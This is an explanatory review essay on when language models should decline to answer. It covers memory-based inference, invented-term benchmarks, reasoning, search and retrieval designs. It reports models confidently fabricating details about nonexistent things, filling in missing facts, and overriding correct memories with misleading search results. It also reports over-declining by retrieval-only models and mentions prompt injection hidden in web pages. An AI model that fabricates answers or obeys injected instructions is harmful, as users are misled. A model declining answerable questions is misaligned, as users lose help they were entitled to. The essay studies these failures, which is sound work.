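Failing to remember something can be evidence that it is false. Collins and colleagues explain this using SCHOLAR, a computer program that taught geography by asking and answering questions. They distinguish closed worlds, where the stored information is complete, from open worlds, where it isn't. If a complete catalogue of rocks brought back from the Moon lists no basalt, none of them is basalt. But the United States may have volcanoes even if SCHOLAR's database lists none there.

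People mostly deal with open worlds, where their knowledge is incomplete, yet they often answer "no" because nothing comes to mind. When asked whether South America had oil outside Venezuela, one person replied, "Not particularly." Collins and colleagues think that the person knew facts about the other countries that were less important than oil, and so concluded that they would have heard about any oil there. In fact, other South American countries were making money from oil, though less than Venezuela.

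The researchers programmed SCHOLAR to make the same inference. To decide whether Guyana produces rubber, the program compares how much it has stored about Guyana's farming with how prominent rubber is in its entries for Peru and Colombia. A detailed entry for Guyana that doesn't mention rubber makes a "no" more certain.

Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested what makes the inference convincing. They had asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon, and he was sure he hadn't, because nobody would forget it. He would have had less reason to be sure if they had asked about a junior diplomat.

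In their first experiment, 14 students rated how likely various events were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). For example, they rated how likely it was that someone who had seen an oriole and a starling had also seen a robin. In other versions, the students also read that the person didn't remember seeing one, which lowered the average rating from 1.26 to −0.78. The drop was 3.36 points for memorable things such as a robin and 0.71 for less memorable ones such as a wren. The students also treated not remembering as stronger evidence against the event when the person was an expert, with an average rating of −1.46 compared with −0.10 for a novice.

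These ratings show what students find convincing, not whether the inference is correct. Bayes' rule shows when it is. Let a be the probability that a claim is true before searching memory, and r the probability of remembering it if it is true. If nothing comes to mind, the claim's probability becomes

a(1 − r) / (a(1 − r) + 1 − a)

With a = 0.5, someone who would almost certainly remember the event (r = 0.95) should put the probability that it happened at about 5%. Someone who probably wouldn't remember it (r = 0.2) should still put it at 44%. The inference is therefore sound when the fact is important and the person knows the area well, because both raise r. Other evidence can outweigh it. Gentner and Collins imagine that the man had lived in San Clemente when Nixon did. If that made a = 0.95, the probability that he had forgotten a handshake would be 49% even with r = 0.95.

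It is hard to judge r for oneself. Gentner and Collins suspected that people go by how many similar things they can remember. In a second experiment, with 14 other students, the people in the scenarios remembered either two or five similar things. Forgetting should have been stronger evidence when they remembered five, but it lowered ratings by only 0.63 points, compared with 1.32 when they remembered two. The longer list may have drawn attention away from what the person knew. The experiment does not show how people judge their own expertise.

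### Whether a model can make the same inference

Developers train large language models on so much text that r ought to be high for anything important. But unlike SCHOLAR, a model has no list of entries to inspect. It would need some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar, like the one Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that sign would have to affect its answer.

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this by making up more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", from parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They then asked models whether each thing existed, or asked for details such as its meaning, date or place of origin.

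At its low reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B accepted 4% of the invented terms as real when asked directly whether they existed, but explained 55% of them when asked what they meant. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 3% and explained 35%. These models can often work out that a term doesn't exist, but they do so less reliably when the question assumes it does. Asking a model to check that a term exists before explaining it might help, although Jung and Gonen did not test this. It would help less with invented names of events and creative works, because Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 29% of those when asked directly.

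Some of the "inventions" may be reasonable inferences. For example, anyone who knows that levamisole is a drug could work out that the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" should mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug. Jung and Gonen count a reply as declining if it breaks a name down and offers a guess, but they count a confident explanation as a hallucination even when its content is sensible.

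Expertise also helps models less reliably than Gentner and Collins's students expected it to help people. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, gave information about 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But BioMistral did so more often than the general Mistral model (76% against 67%), as did the legal model SaulLM (90% against 64%). Specialised training may teach a model how experts write without teaching it which terms they use.

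For rare terms that do exist, r is low even for a model, so the right reply is "I don't know it" rather than "it doesn't exist". Across models and question types, how often models declined to answer about invented terms correlated much more closely with how often they declined for rare real terms (0.76) than for common ones (0.32). Models therefore seem to respond to how unfamiliar a term is, but unfamiliarity doesn't show whether the term exists.

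### How reasoning helps recall

Models that write out their reasoning before answering get more facts right, and most of the improvement seems to come from better recall rather than inference. Gekhman and colleagues found that questions needing several steps benefited no more than simple ones, although their data included few multi-step questions.

The list of Nepal's kings showed that true clues can bring back a forgotten name, but reasoning can also help when it contains no clues. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On a checked set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the model got 20.6% right without reasoning, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with its own reasoning. On questions about people and other entities, the figures were 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%.

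Most of the gain on a single attempt therefore appeared with meaningless text. Some of it may come just from switching the model into thinking mode, but repeating the sentence worked better than writing it once, so the extra computation also seems to help. But on the SimpleQA questions, filler of more than about 2,000 tokens made results worse again. Real clues mattered more when the researchers gave the model up to 100 attempts and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. That is a good test of what the model has stored, but a user normally sees one answer and wouldn't know which of 100 to believe.

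Models don't always use their reasoning well when recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt found that telling GPT-OSS-20B, already a reasoning model, to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of trivia questions. The same instruction didn't help with mathematics. Developers mostly train reasoning on mathematics and code, so a model may not have learned the best way to search its memory. Ma and Hewitt also report that further training can teach a model to do this better.

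### Whether reasoning models make up more

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on six sets of questions that need long answers. Both made more false statements than the corresponding models without reasoning. QwQ-32B also gave more detail than its counterpart, but DeepSeek-R1 gave less.

The table puts this beside the results on recall and invented terms.

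| Source | Comparison | Measure | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash, thinking off or on | Right answers to short questions | 20.6% | 27.9% |
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Qwen-2.5-32B or QwQ-32B | Factual precision of long answers | 51.4 | 38.3 |
| Jung and Gonen | GPT-OSS-20B, low or medium effort | Invented terms explained | 54.8% | 41.0% |

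Only the QwQ comparison involves a difference in training. The other two vary how much the same model reasons, and in both, more reasoning improved the results. This suggests that the training that produces reasoning models may do more harm than the reasoning itself, although three comparisons on different tasks can't prove it.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) also suggests that training affects how much reasoning models hallucinate. DeepSeek reported that R1 did better on SimpleQA, while OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated more. The paper found more hallucination in models that had learned to reason only by imitating another model's output, or only by reinforcement learning without examples to start from. Combining the two seemed to avoid the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that reasoning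 models in general hallucinate more on simple factual questions. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this as an open question for models that went through the full training sequence.

The earlier comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini is a reason not to generalize about reasoning models. Both are reasoning models, but o4-mini gave far more wrong answers on the same questions, mostly because it hardly ever declined to answer.

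### Reasoning about unanswerable questions

Remembering more facts doesn't help with a question like "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", because the answer depends on the dog's weight, which the question doesn't mention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of whether models notice such problems.

They combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some questions had no known answer, a false premise or an answer that had changed since training. Others depended on opinion, lacked necessary details or were unclear about what the asker wanted. To make unanswerable mathematics and science questions, they took solvable problems and deleted everything before the final question.

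A reply counted as declining if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what made the question unanswerable. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies, and its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The sampled replies came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models, so the judge may have been less accurate on replies from reasoning models.

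Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models with the models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the other was s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B. The rate at which the models declined to answer unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average after the training. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had made the models better at solving ordinary problems.

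Both models had learned to reason by imitating another model's output, one of the methods that *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* links to more false answers. The 24% may therefore reflect that method more than reasoning models in general. However, reinforcement learning may also reduce declining. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, and found that it declined less often after the final stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward answers that software could verify as correct.

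Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its rate of declining unanswerable ones stayed level or fell. Results for o1 were mixed. The models often produced reasoning that expressed doubt, followed by a definite answer.

### Building a case for a guess

Reasoning can both improve recall and encourage false answers, because the model predicts its answer from everything it has written so far, including any false clues. In one of Kirichenko and colleagues' examples, s1 made up the missing detail in a word problem and then solved the problem correctly using that detail, so its answer was worthless even though its reasoning looked sound.

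Gekhman and colleagues' checks of individual facts support this account. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Discarding the attempts that mentioned a false fact or no facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. But the researchers used a model with web search to check the facts, and anyone with web search could usually look up the answer instead.

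Training can then teach a model to rely on the argument it has built. Rewards that count only right answers encourage guessing, as accuracy scoring does, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that they bias reasoning models towards definite answers. The doubts that appear in these models' reasoning fit this explanation, since a reward based only on the final answer gives a model no incentive to act on them.

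A model can therefore recall more facts with reasoning and still become less reliable. Suppose that without reasoning, a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 50. With reasoning, it gets 40 right and 50 wrong, and declines 10. Its accuracy rises by 10 points, but it scores worse at any L above one third. Two studies of this model could disagree on whether reasoning helped if one counted only right answers and the other only wrong ones.

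### Stopping when doubts accumulate

If models write down doubts and then ignore them, outside software could act on those doubts instead. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how four models reasoned about solvable mathematics problems and about versions with information missing. They used the differences to compile 102 phrases that signal doubt, such as "impossible to determine".

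Their software counts these phrases as the model writes and stops it if there are too many. The developer first runs the model on solvable problems to find the average gap between phrases, μ, and its variance, σ². After t tokens containing N phrases, the software calculates

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

Suppose μ and σ are both 100 tokens. A 1,000-token stretch would normally contain about 10 phrases. If a stretch contains 20 instead, Z is about 3.2, which would rarely happen by chance on a solvable problem. The software checks every 250 tokens, and the cut-off allows for these repeated checks. If Z exceeds the cut-off, a developer can have the assistant say that it doesn't know or ask for the missing information.

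The researchers tested this rule on 12 reasoning models, with these average results on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Problem set | Unanswerable, declined without the rule | Unanswerable, stopped by the rule | Solvable, stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 6.8% | 69.8% | 3.8% |
| UMWP | 9.0% | 46.8% | 2.9% |
| MiP | 1.1% | 71.2% | 1.1% |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 0.5% | 66.4% | 0.8% |

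A second rule, which sets a limit on the share of doubtful phrases, caught slightly more unanswerable problems but also stopped more solvable ones. Telling the models to answer only if confident had little effect on three of the four sets. Kirichenko and colleagues had more success with a prompt that described when a model should decline, so the instruction may need to be specific.

The mistakes matter more in ordinary use, where most questions have answers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 problems are unanswerable and the GSM-MC rates apply. The rule would stop about 35 unanswerable problems and 36 solvable ones, so about half of its stops would be wrong. That may be tolerable if the assistant only asks the user to check the question, but not if it says the problem has no solution.

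The method also depends on the model expressing doubt. On UMWP problems, the model's reasoning was often so short that it finished before the first check. Xie and colleagues' rules caught about 82–85% as many unanswerable problems as a classifier trained on labelled examples of the test problems, which limits how much better phrase lists could help. A half-remembered date may be even harder to catch, because a model that fills its reasoning with plausible but false facts may never write that the answer can't be determined.

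## What changes when models can search

A model with a search tool can look up facts it doesn't remember. The tool might also help it decline, because a search that finds nothing is some evidence that there is nothing to find. In tests, search nearly always makes answers more accurate. Its effect on declining ranges from slight harm to a large improvement, depending mostly on what the model searches and why the question has no answer.

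### A test of over-searching

Over-searching means searching when it cannot improve the response. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured it with 594 unanswerable questions and 594 answerable ones of similar wording and length. (They are a different team from the one that designed the early-stopping rules for reasoning models.)

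Of the unanswerable questions, 146 are about something unknown, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Another 192 have a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", which is paired with an answerable question about how many cubs a tiger has. Another 256 leave out a necessary detail, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the American state.

Nine models from 2024 and 2025 answered the questions with and without search. The search tool returned three passages of about 100 words from an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and a model could use it up to 10 times per question. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies. A model could decline correctly by admitting ignorance, asking for the missing detail or pointing out the false premise.

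Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Xie and colleagues also report that it reduced correct declining by 12.8%, which is a relative fall from an average of 54.7% to 47.7%. However, the paper's results for individual models average 53.6% without search, not 54.7%, so the fall is 5.9 percentage points. More than half of it comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell by about 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, rose slightly.

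This table, calculated from the individual results, leaves out Hermes3-3B:

| Type of question | Declined correctly, no search | Declined correctly, with search | Answerable partners right, no search | Answerable partners right, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 63.1% | 63.5% | 43.6% | 62.0% |
| False premise | 67.8% | 64.1% | 54.2% | 66.4% |
| Missing detail | 27.1% | 23.2% | 76.4% | 83.6% |

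Search made almost no difference to how often these eight models declined to answer questions whose answers were unknown. On the other two types of question, it lowered the rate of correct declining by just under 4 points. A much bigger problem is that the models answered about three-quarters of the questions that were missing a detail, whether or not they could search.

If a correct decline counts as much as a right answer, these models respond correctly more often with search unless about 84% or more of the questions are unanswerable, a share that few assistants encounter.

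The grading may also exaggerate the fall. Under a special rule for search, a reply that expressed doubt did not count as declining if the model had kept searching. One of the paper's examples of failure is debatable. Asked the garbled question "We has been at war for how many years?", GPT-4o-mini searched twice, listed four current conflicts and said their lengths varied. The grading instructions elsewhere accept a reply that covers several perspectives on an unclear question, so this could have counted as a correct decline.

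### What the extra searches cost

Xie and colleagues combine cost and correctness in a measure they call tokens per correctness:

(tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) / correct responses

A model that writes 300 tokens, reads 800 and searches once uses 1,000 units on a question. If half of its responses are correct, it scores 2,000. Lower scores are better, and the average score across the nine models was 382 without search and 765 with it.

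The weights are supposed to reflect prices of $0.15 per million tokens read, $0.60 per million tokens written and $5 per thousand searches. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 written tokens, but the weights count it as 500, so the measure makes searching look far cheaper than it was.

A search can raise the cost per correct response even when it corrects an answer, so a higher cost doesn't prove that the searches were wasted. An experiment that varied the number of searches o4-mini could make provides better evidence. The model's average accuracy across answerable and unanswerable questions was 57.40% with no searches, 59.85% with one and 60.85% with up to three. Allowing up to 19 gave 60.05%, at almost twice the cost of allowing three. Correct declining fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with up to 19.

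The researchers also cut short the searches behind six models' correct responses to find the fewest that would have produced the same outcome. The models averaged 0.62 searches per correct response and needed 0.36. They searched 70% more than necessary, but this was only about one extra search for every four correct responses.

The evidence that reasoning makes over-searching worse is weak. When o4-mini's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, while its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%. In the main experiment, at its default effort, it declined 49.2% of unanswerable questions, so its results differed more between experiments than between low and high effort. Raising the effort had a much clearer effect on cost, nearly tripling the cost per correct response. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research,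 a system built for long investigations, gave the most accurate answers of the three OpenAI systems compared, but its cost per correct response was 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search.

Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect whether a model declines to answer. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of up to nine turns that ended with the same test questions. The model became less likely to decline an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones, but after a run of unanswerable ones it declined about as well as before or slightly better. Costs rose with the length of the conversation in both cases.

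### Why a failed search leads to another

Text records what people know much more often than it says that something is unknown. Thousands of pages give the locations of real cities, but few explain that a particular question has no answer. When a search returns only loosely related pages, the model has little evidence to tell whether the answer doesn't exist or the query was poor, so searching again looks reasonable.

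The number of passages retrieved fits this explanation. At three passages per search, GPT-4o-mini made about 1.5 searches per unanswerable question and 0.6 per answerable one. The other four models with published counts also searched roughly twice as often for unanswerable questions. Only 13–22% of the passages they retrieved for these questions gave any sign that the question was flawed or had no answer.

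Xie and colleagues call such passages negative evidence, and passages that seem to support an answer positive evidence. Declining varied greatly with the balance between them. These are averages for six models, calculated from the individual results:

| Evidence retrieved for an unanswerable question | Declined correctly |
|---|---|
| Only positive | 17% |
| At least as much positive as negative | 50% |
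| More negative than positive | 76% |
| Only negative | 92% |

The association is strong, but the passages may not have caused all of it. Pages about Atlantis often include the fact that nobody has found it, and a model may have already learned this in training. But few pages contain a warning that a question has left out a detail, and models seldom declined questions with missing details even without search. The size of each group is also unclear, because the percentages meant to show it add up to 200%.

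The researchers tested the explanation directly. For each question, they wrote ten documents explaining why the information was unavailable and added them to the searchable collection. Correct declining rose by only 3.6 points. The search may have ranked the documents too low to return them, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect.

The source that a model searches also matters. This table gives averages for the same six models, with the first row calculated from the main experiment:

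| Source | Right on answerable questions | Declined correctly | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 59.8% | 52.5% | 324 |
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Assorted web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

The rate of correct declining was 6 points lower with live web search than without search, so the small fall in the main experiment may understate the problem for an ordinary assistant. The assorted web text made searching much more expensive but reduced correct declining no more than the 2025 Wikipedia did. A model may be less likely to attempt an answer when the pages are plainly useless than when they almost answer the question.

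Anyone who repeats the live test should first update its answers. The test lists Qatar as the host of the last World Cup, but Canada, Mexico and the United States have since hosted the 2026 tournament.

### Prompts that encourage declining

Besides adding documents, Xie and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. The first warned the model that a question might be unanswerable and told it to reply "I don't know" if so. The second added five worked examples to this warning. The third had the model classify the question as answerable or not before trying to answer it.

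| Remedy | Right on answerable questions | Declined correctly | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warning | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Warning with examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Classifying first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Added documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The plain warning raised correct declining by 10 points, over four times the drop from searching Wikipedia for these models. Much of the failure to decline therefore seems to come from the model's default behaviour rather than from its search results. The warning was not tested without search, so the results don't show whether search still reduces correct declining once a model has been told that it may decline.

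The worked examples may have helped partly because they resemble the test. The examples include questions about who will be president of the United States in 2050 and what the capital of the moon is.

These gains would also look different in ordinary use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable. The warning with examples would add about 7 correct declines but lose about 17 right answers. If all 17 became "I don't know", the warning would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer lost more than about 2.6 points. That threshold would be lower if the warning also prevented some wrong answers to answerable questions.

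### One retrieval and several

Retrieval can also make a model much more likely to decline. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *DeclineCraft* using the video game Minecraft, whose developers regularly add new items. They gave models access to 2,642 pages of a Minecraft wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, then asked 700 questions that those pages answer and 300 about features that the wiki documented only later.

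One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The older pages describe leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, but not copper. A reply counted as a correct decline only if the model admitted that it lacked the answer. Denying that copper horse armour exists counted as a failure, because the developers could have added it after those pages were written. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, accept a denial as the right response to a false premise.

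The researchers tested 27 models, some with thinking both on and off, for 40 combinations. In the second condition below, software automatically retrieved five passages. In the third, the model could request up to two more retrievals if it judged those passages insufficient.

| Condition | Admitted not knowing | Denied that the feature exists | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 32.4% | 24.3% |
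| One retrieval | 56.4% | 13.8% | 68.5% |
| Up to three retrievals | 46.4% | 17.5% | 69.3% |

One retrieval increased correct declining by more than chance would explain in 38 of the 40 combinations. The option to retrieve more then lowered it in 30 of them. If denials also counted as declining, the rates would be about 50% without retrieval, 70% with one retrieval and 64% with the option to retrieve more, so the rise and the fall would both remain but be smaller.

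A question about the "Sulfur Cube", a creature added after the cut-off, shows how the second change can happen. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B invented three varieties of it. After one retrieval, the model correctly said that the retrieved passages didn't contain the answer. After more retrievals, it found a page about a different creature, the Magma Cube, claimed that people sometimes call it a Sulfur Cube, and listed its three sizes.

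Part of the fall in correct declining may come from having more text to read. In a comparison of 11 models, the rate of correct declining was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages retrieved at once, and 44.9% with repeated retrieval. The repeated-retrieval setup also used new queries and prompted the model to judge whether the passages were enough to answer the question. That wording may have encouraged the model to look for an answer rather than consider declining.

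More sophisticated retrieval didn't make models better at declining. Thakur and colleagues had one model rewrite the query and another put the most relevant passages first. Across 12 models, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 70.1% to 71.4%, but correct declining fell from 54.7% to 49.8%. Simple keyword search gave the highest rate of correct declining, at 59.4%. Few of these differences were reliable for individual models, but they fit the idea that passages close to the topic are especially misleading.

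Retrieval removed most of the average harm that thinking did to correct declining. Without retrieval, turning thinking on lowered correct declining by 14 points on average in the 13 models that allowed the comparison. With one retrieval, the average fall was less than a point, although correct declining still rose in some models and fell in others.

### When the store is a user's own history

The most striking result in favour of retrieval comes from a much smaller store, a user's history. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, compared letting a model search that history with training a small set of extra weights on it so that the model could answer without seeing the history.

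Deng asked 12 questions about each of 50 fictional users. Six were about facts in the user's history, such as where the person lived. The other six were about things the history never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. The right reply to these was that the user hadn't discussed it.

| Type of memory | Right when the fact was present | Right when the fact was missing | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
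| Search, with an instruction to decline | 35.3% | 99.0% | 67.2% |
| Extra weights | 73.7% | 8.7% | 41.2% |
| Extra weights, with an instruction to decline | 70.7% | 53.3% | 62.0% |

The 99% is less impressive beside the 35%, because a model that always replied "we have not discussed that" would detect every missing fact but recall none of the facts that had been discussed. Averaged over both kinds of question, search was only about 5 points better than extra weights with an instruction to decline.

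The search probably found many of the facts that the model failed to report. The tool returned up to five passages, and Deng describes each history as about 3,000 characters long, which would fill roughly three. If so, the model received the whole history and still answered that the user hadn't mentioned the fact.

Deng calls the two instructions identical, but the quoted wordings differ. The model with search was told to decline if the passages weren't relevant, while the model with extra weights was told to decline if it wasn't sure and not to invent a memory. Deng also didn't test search without an instruction, so the results don't show how much of the 99% came from the search itself.

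The gap recurs in another model, Llama-3.1-8B, where search detected 96.7% of missing facts and extra weights detected 3.0%. Giving both methods an instruction still left a difference of 79 points. But this is a preprint by one researcher, and some of its figures conflict. The share of present facts recalled with extra weights is 56.3% in the introduction but 73.7% in the results.

### Closed stores and the open web

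Collins and colleagues' distinction between closed and open worlds helps reconcile these findings. A user's history is a closed world for questions about what the user has said. If the model has read the whole history and found no mention of an allergy, it can truthfully say "we have not discussed that."

The Minecraft wiki is less complete, but a failed search of it is still informative. The five retrieved passages included the intended one for 91% of the answerable questions. Since 70% of all the questions were answerable, Bayes' rule gives only about a 17% chance that the wiki contained the answer when the intended passage wasn't among the five. Declining is usually right in that case, but saying that the item doesn't exist isn't, because the wiki was a fixed collection of old facts about a game that kept changing.

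The web is so large that a searcher can seldom check every relevant page. If there is a 50% chance that an answer exists, and a search would find an existing answer only half the time, a failed search still leaves a one in three chance that the answer exists, so another query may be worth trying.

However, about three-quarters of the unanswerable questions that Xie and colleagues used had a false premise or a missing detail, so the problem was in the question rather than in the completeness of the search. For example, a search for the capital of Georgia returns Atlanta or Tbilisi. The model has to notice the ambiguity itself, which is harder once it has found a good answer to one reading.

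The tests also had different baselines. Models without retrieval declined only 17% of the time on the Minecraft questions, which left plenty of room to improve. In the over-searching test, models without search already declined more than half of the unanswerable questions. The Minecraft prompt also gave models a sentence to use when declining, and the over-searching results show that inviting models to decline can make a large difference.

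### Searching too little

A model can also fail by answering from memory when a search would have helped. The assistants in the PGGB example made this mistake if they could have searched but did not.

Xie and colleagues could not detect such failures by cutting searches short, because they applied that method only to responses that were already correct. Their passage counts suggest that under-searching happened in the same experiments. GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Kimi-K2 each made at most 369 searches on the 594 answerable questions, so each answered at least 38% of them without searching. Each also got 27–28% of the answerable questions wrong. The paper doesn't report how many of the wrong answers came without a search, but it would be surprising if none did.

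Discouraging over-searching could make this worse. When GPT-4o-mini was given the warning and worked examples, its cost per correct response fell from 828 to 270, so it can have searched at most about once every three questions. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.7% to 67.5%. Some of that drop may come from declining more often, but a model that searches so seldom will probably also miss answers it could have found.

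Models on the Minecraft test may have stopped too early as well. The first five passages lacked the intended one for 9% of the answerable questions, yet letting models retrieve more raised accuracy by less than 1 point. For eight of the models, accuracy rose by 1.8 points when they were given ten passages and by 1.1 points when they decided whether to ask for more. The difference is small, and poor follow-up queries, not only too few requests, could explain it.

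A model that searches as often on easy questions as on hard ones wastes effort on the easy ones and may stop too soon on the hard ones. Developers can train models to search more selectively, but a limit on the number of searches applies regardless of how hard the question is.

### Search results that override memory

Search can also replace a model's correct answer with a wrong one. Asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 without search replied that nobody has established that the city existed. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania. GPT-4o-mini without search said that dragons are mythical and that cotton rats don't eat them. After one search, it named two lizards called water dragons and said that they could eat the rats, reversing predator and prey in the question.

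Xie and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. The averages can't show this either, because a 13-point gain in accuracy could mean that search corrected 13 answers in every 100 and spoiled none, or that it corrected 18 and spoiled 5.

When a page contradicts an answer the model remembers, the model should become less confident in its answer but not automatically adopt the page's. Suppose the model's memory is right with probability 0.9 and the page with probability 0.7, their errors are independent, and the two disagree. The remembered answer is then right with probability 0.73 and the page's answer with probability 0.19. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, neither reaches the 0.75 threshold for answering, so the model does best to decline or report the conflict. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the model should keep the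 answer it remembered.

Telling a model to trust only what it retrieves avoids this weighing but discards useful knowledge. Thakur and colleagues gave six models such an instruction, along with a single passage for each question. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. When they could also use their own knowledge, they declined only 5–19% of the answerable questions. Fewer than half of the answerable questions came with the intended passage, so a model that followed the instruction had to decline many of them even if it remembered the answer.

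Training can have a similar effect. Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to decline whenever the retrieved documents don't contain the answer, correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on them fell from 49.1% to 22.7%.

Models sometimes overlook an answer even when the search has found it. When asked which animal would make a cave spider run away, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that the retrieved passages didn't contain the answer, although the first passage described cave spiders as scared of armadillos.

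## How developers build the choice into assistants

Developers can make an assistant search every time, have a separate program decide whether to search, write rules for the model, train it to choose well, or let the user turn search on or off. A single product may combine several of these.

### Searching every time

In the simplest design, the model doesn't decide whether to search. Software sends every question to a search engine or document store and adds the results to the model's context before the model writes anything. This prevents the model from skipping a search it needs, as the assistants asked about PGGB may have done. In the Minecraft tests, one automatic retrieval also made models much more likely to respond that they didn't have an answer.

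A developer whose assistant answers 10 million questions a day would pay $50,000 a day to search once for each question, assuming the price of $5 per thousand searches that Xie and colleagues used in their study of over-searching. Users would also have to wait for the results, even for a simple question like what the capital of Australia is.

Each search also gives the model text written by strangers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists the risk that a model will obey malicious instructions hidden in a website. OpenAI therefore gives search results no authority by default, so the model may use them as information but should ignore any instructions they contain. A model that sometimes follows such instructions takes a small risk with every search.

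Searching every time makes most sense for something like a company's help desk, where nearly every question is about the documents in the store.

### A separate program that decides

A small program can instead read each question first and predict whether a search would help. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tried an early version in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They had found that models answered well from memory about popular subjects and badly about obscure ones. Retrieved passages helped with obscure subjects but sometimes turned right answers about popular ones into wrong ones. Their program therefore looked up how many visits the subject's Wikipedia page received, and retrieved passages only if the number was below a cut-off. They set a separate cut-off for each type of question, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. With GPT-3, this produced more right answers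 than always retrieving or never retrieving.

This method is weak because it measures how popular the subject is, not how well known the fact is. A film star's page may have millions of visits, while the name of the star's primary school appears on only one website. Anthropic's researchers described a similar problem inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name could stop the model from declining. Page visits also don't show whether a fact has changed. And the rule would trigger a search for every unknown person's birthday, even though the search can't find it.

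A trained classifier can use more clues, but it still has to predict which questions another model can answer. OpenAI argues that a model can need much less computation to recognize its limits than to answer correctly. For example, a small model with no Māori can respond "I don't know", while one with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. That argument concerns a model assessing its own abilities, though, and a separate classifier trained on one model's mistakes may not predict the next model's mistakes well.

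Developers already use programs like this to choose between models. In 2025, ChatGPT had a router that sent sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Anthropic sends some requests for Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5 for safety reasons. According to Opus 5's standing instructions, reproduced in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the company set this router conservatively. The instructions add that it sometimes catches harmless requests but triggers in less than 5% of sessions on average.

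A program that routes questions to search also has to balance missed searches against unnecessary ones. In the author's own hypothetical calculation, 300 of 1,000 questions need a search, which would raise the chance of a right answer to each from 0.3 to 0.9. The program sends 270 of these to search and misses 30. It also sends 70 of the other 700, where searching makes no difference. Compared with searching every time, this saves 660 searches, or 66 points if each search deducts 0.1 points.

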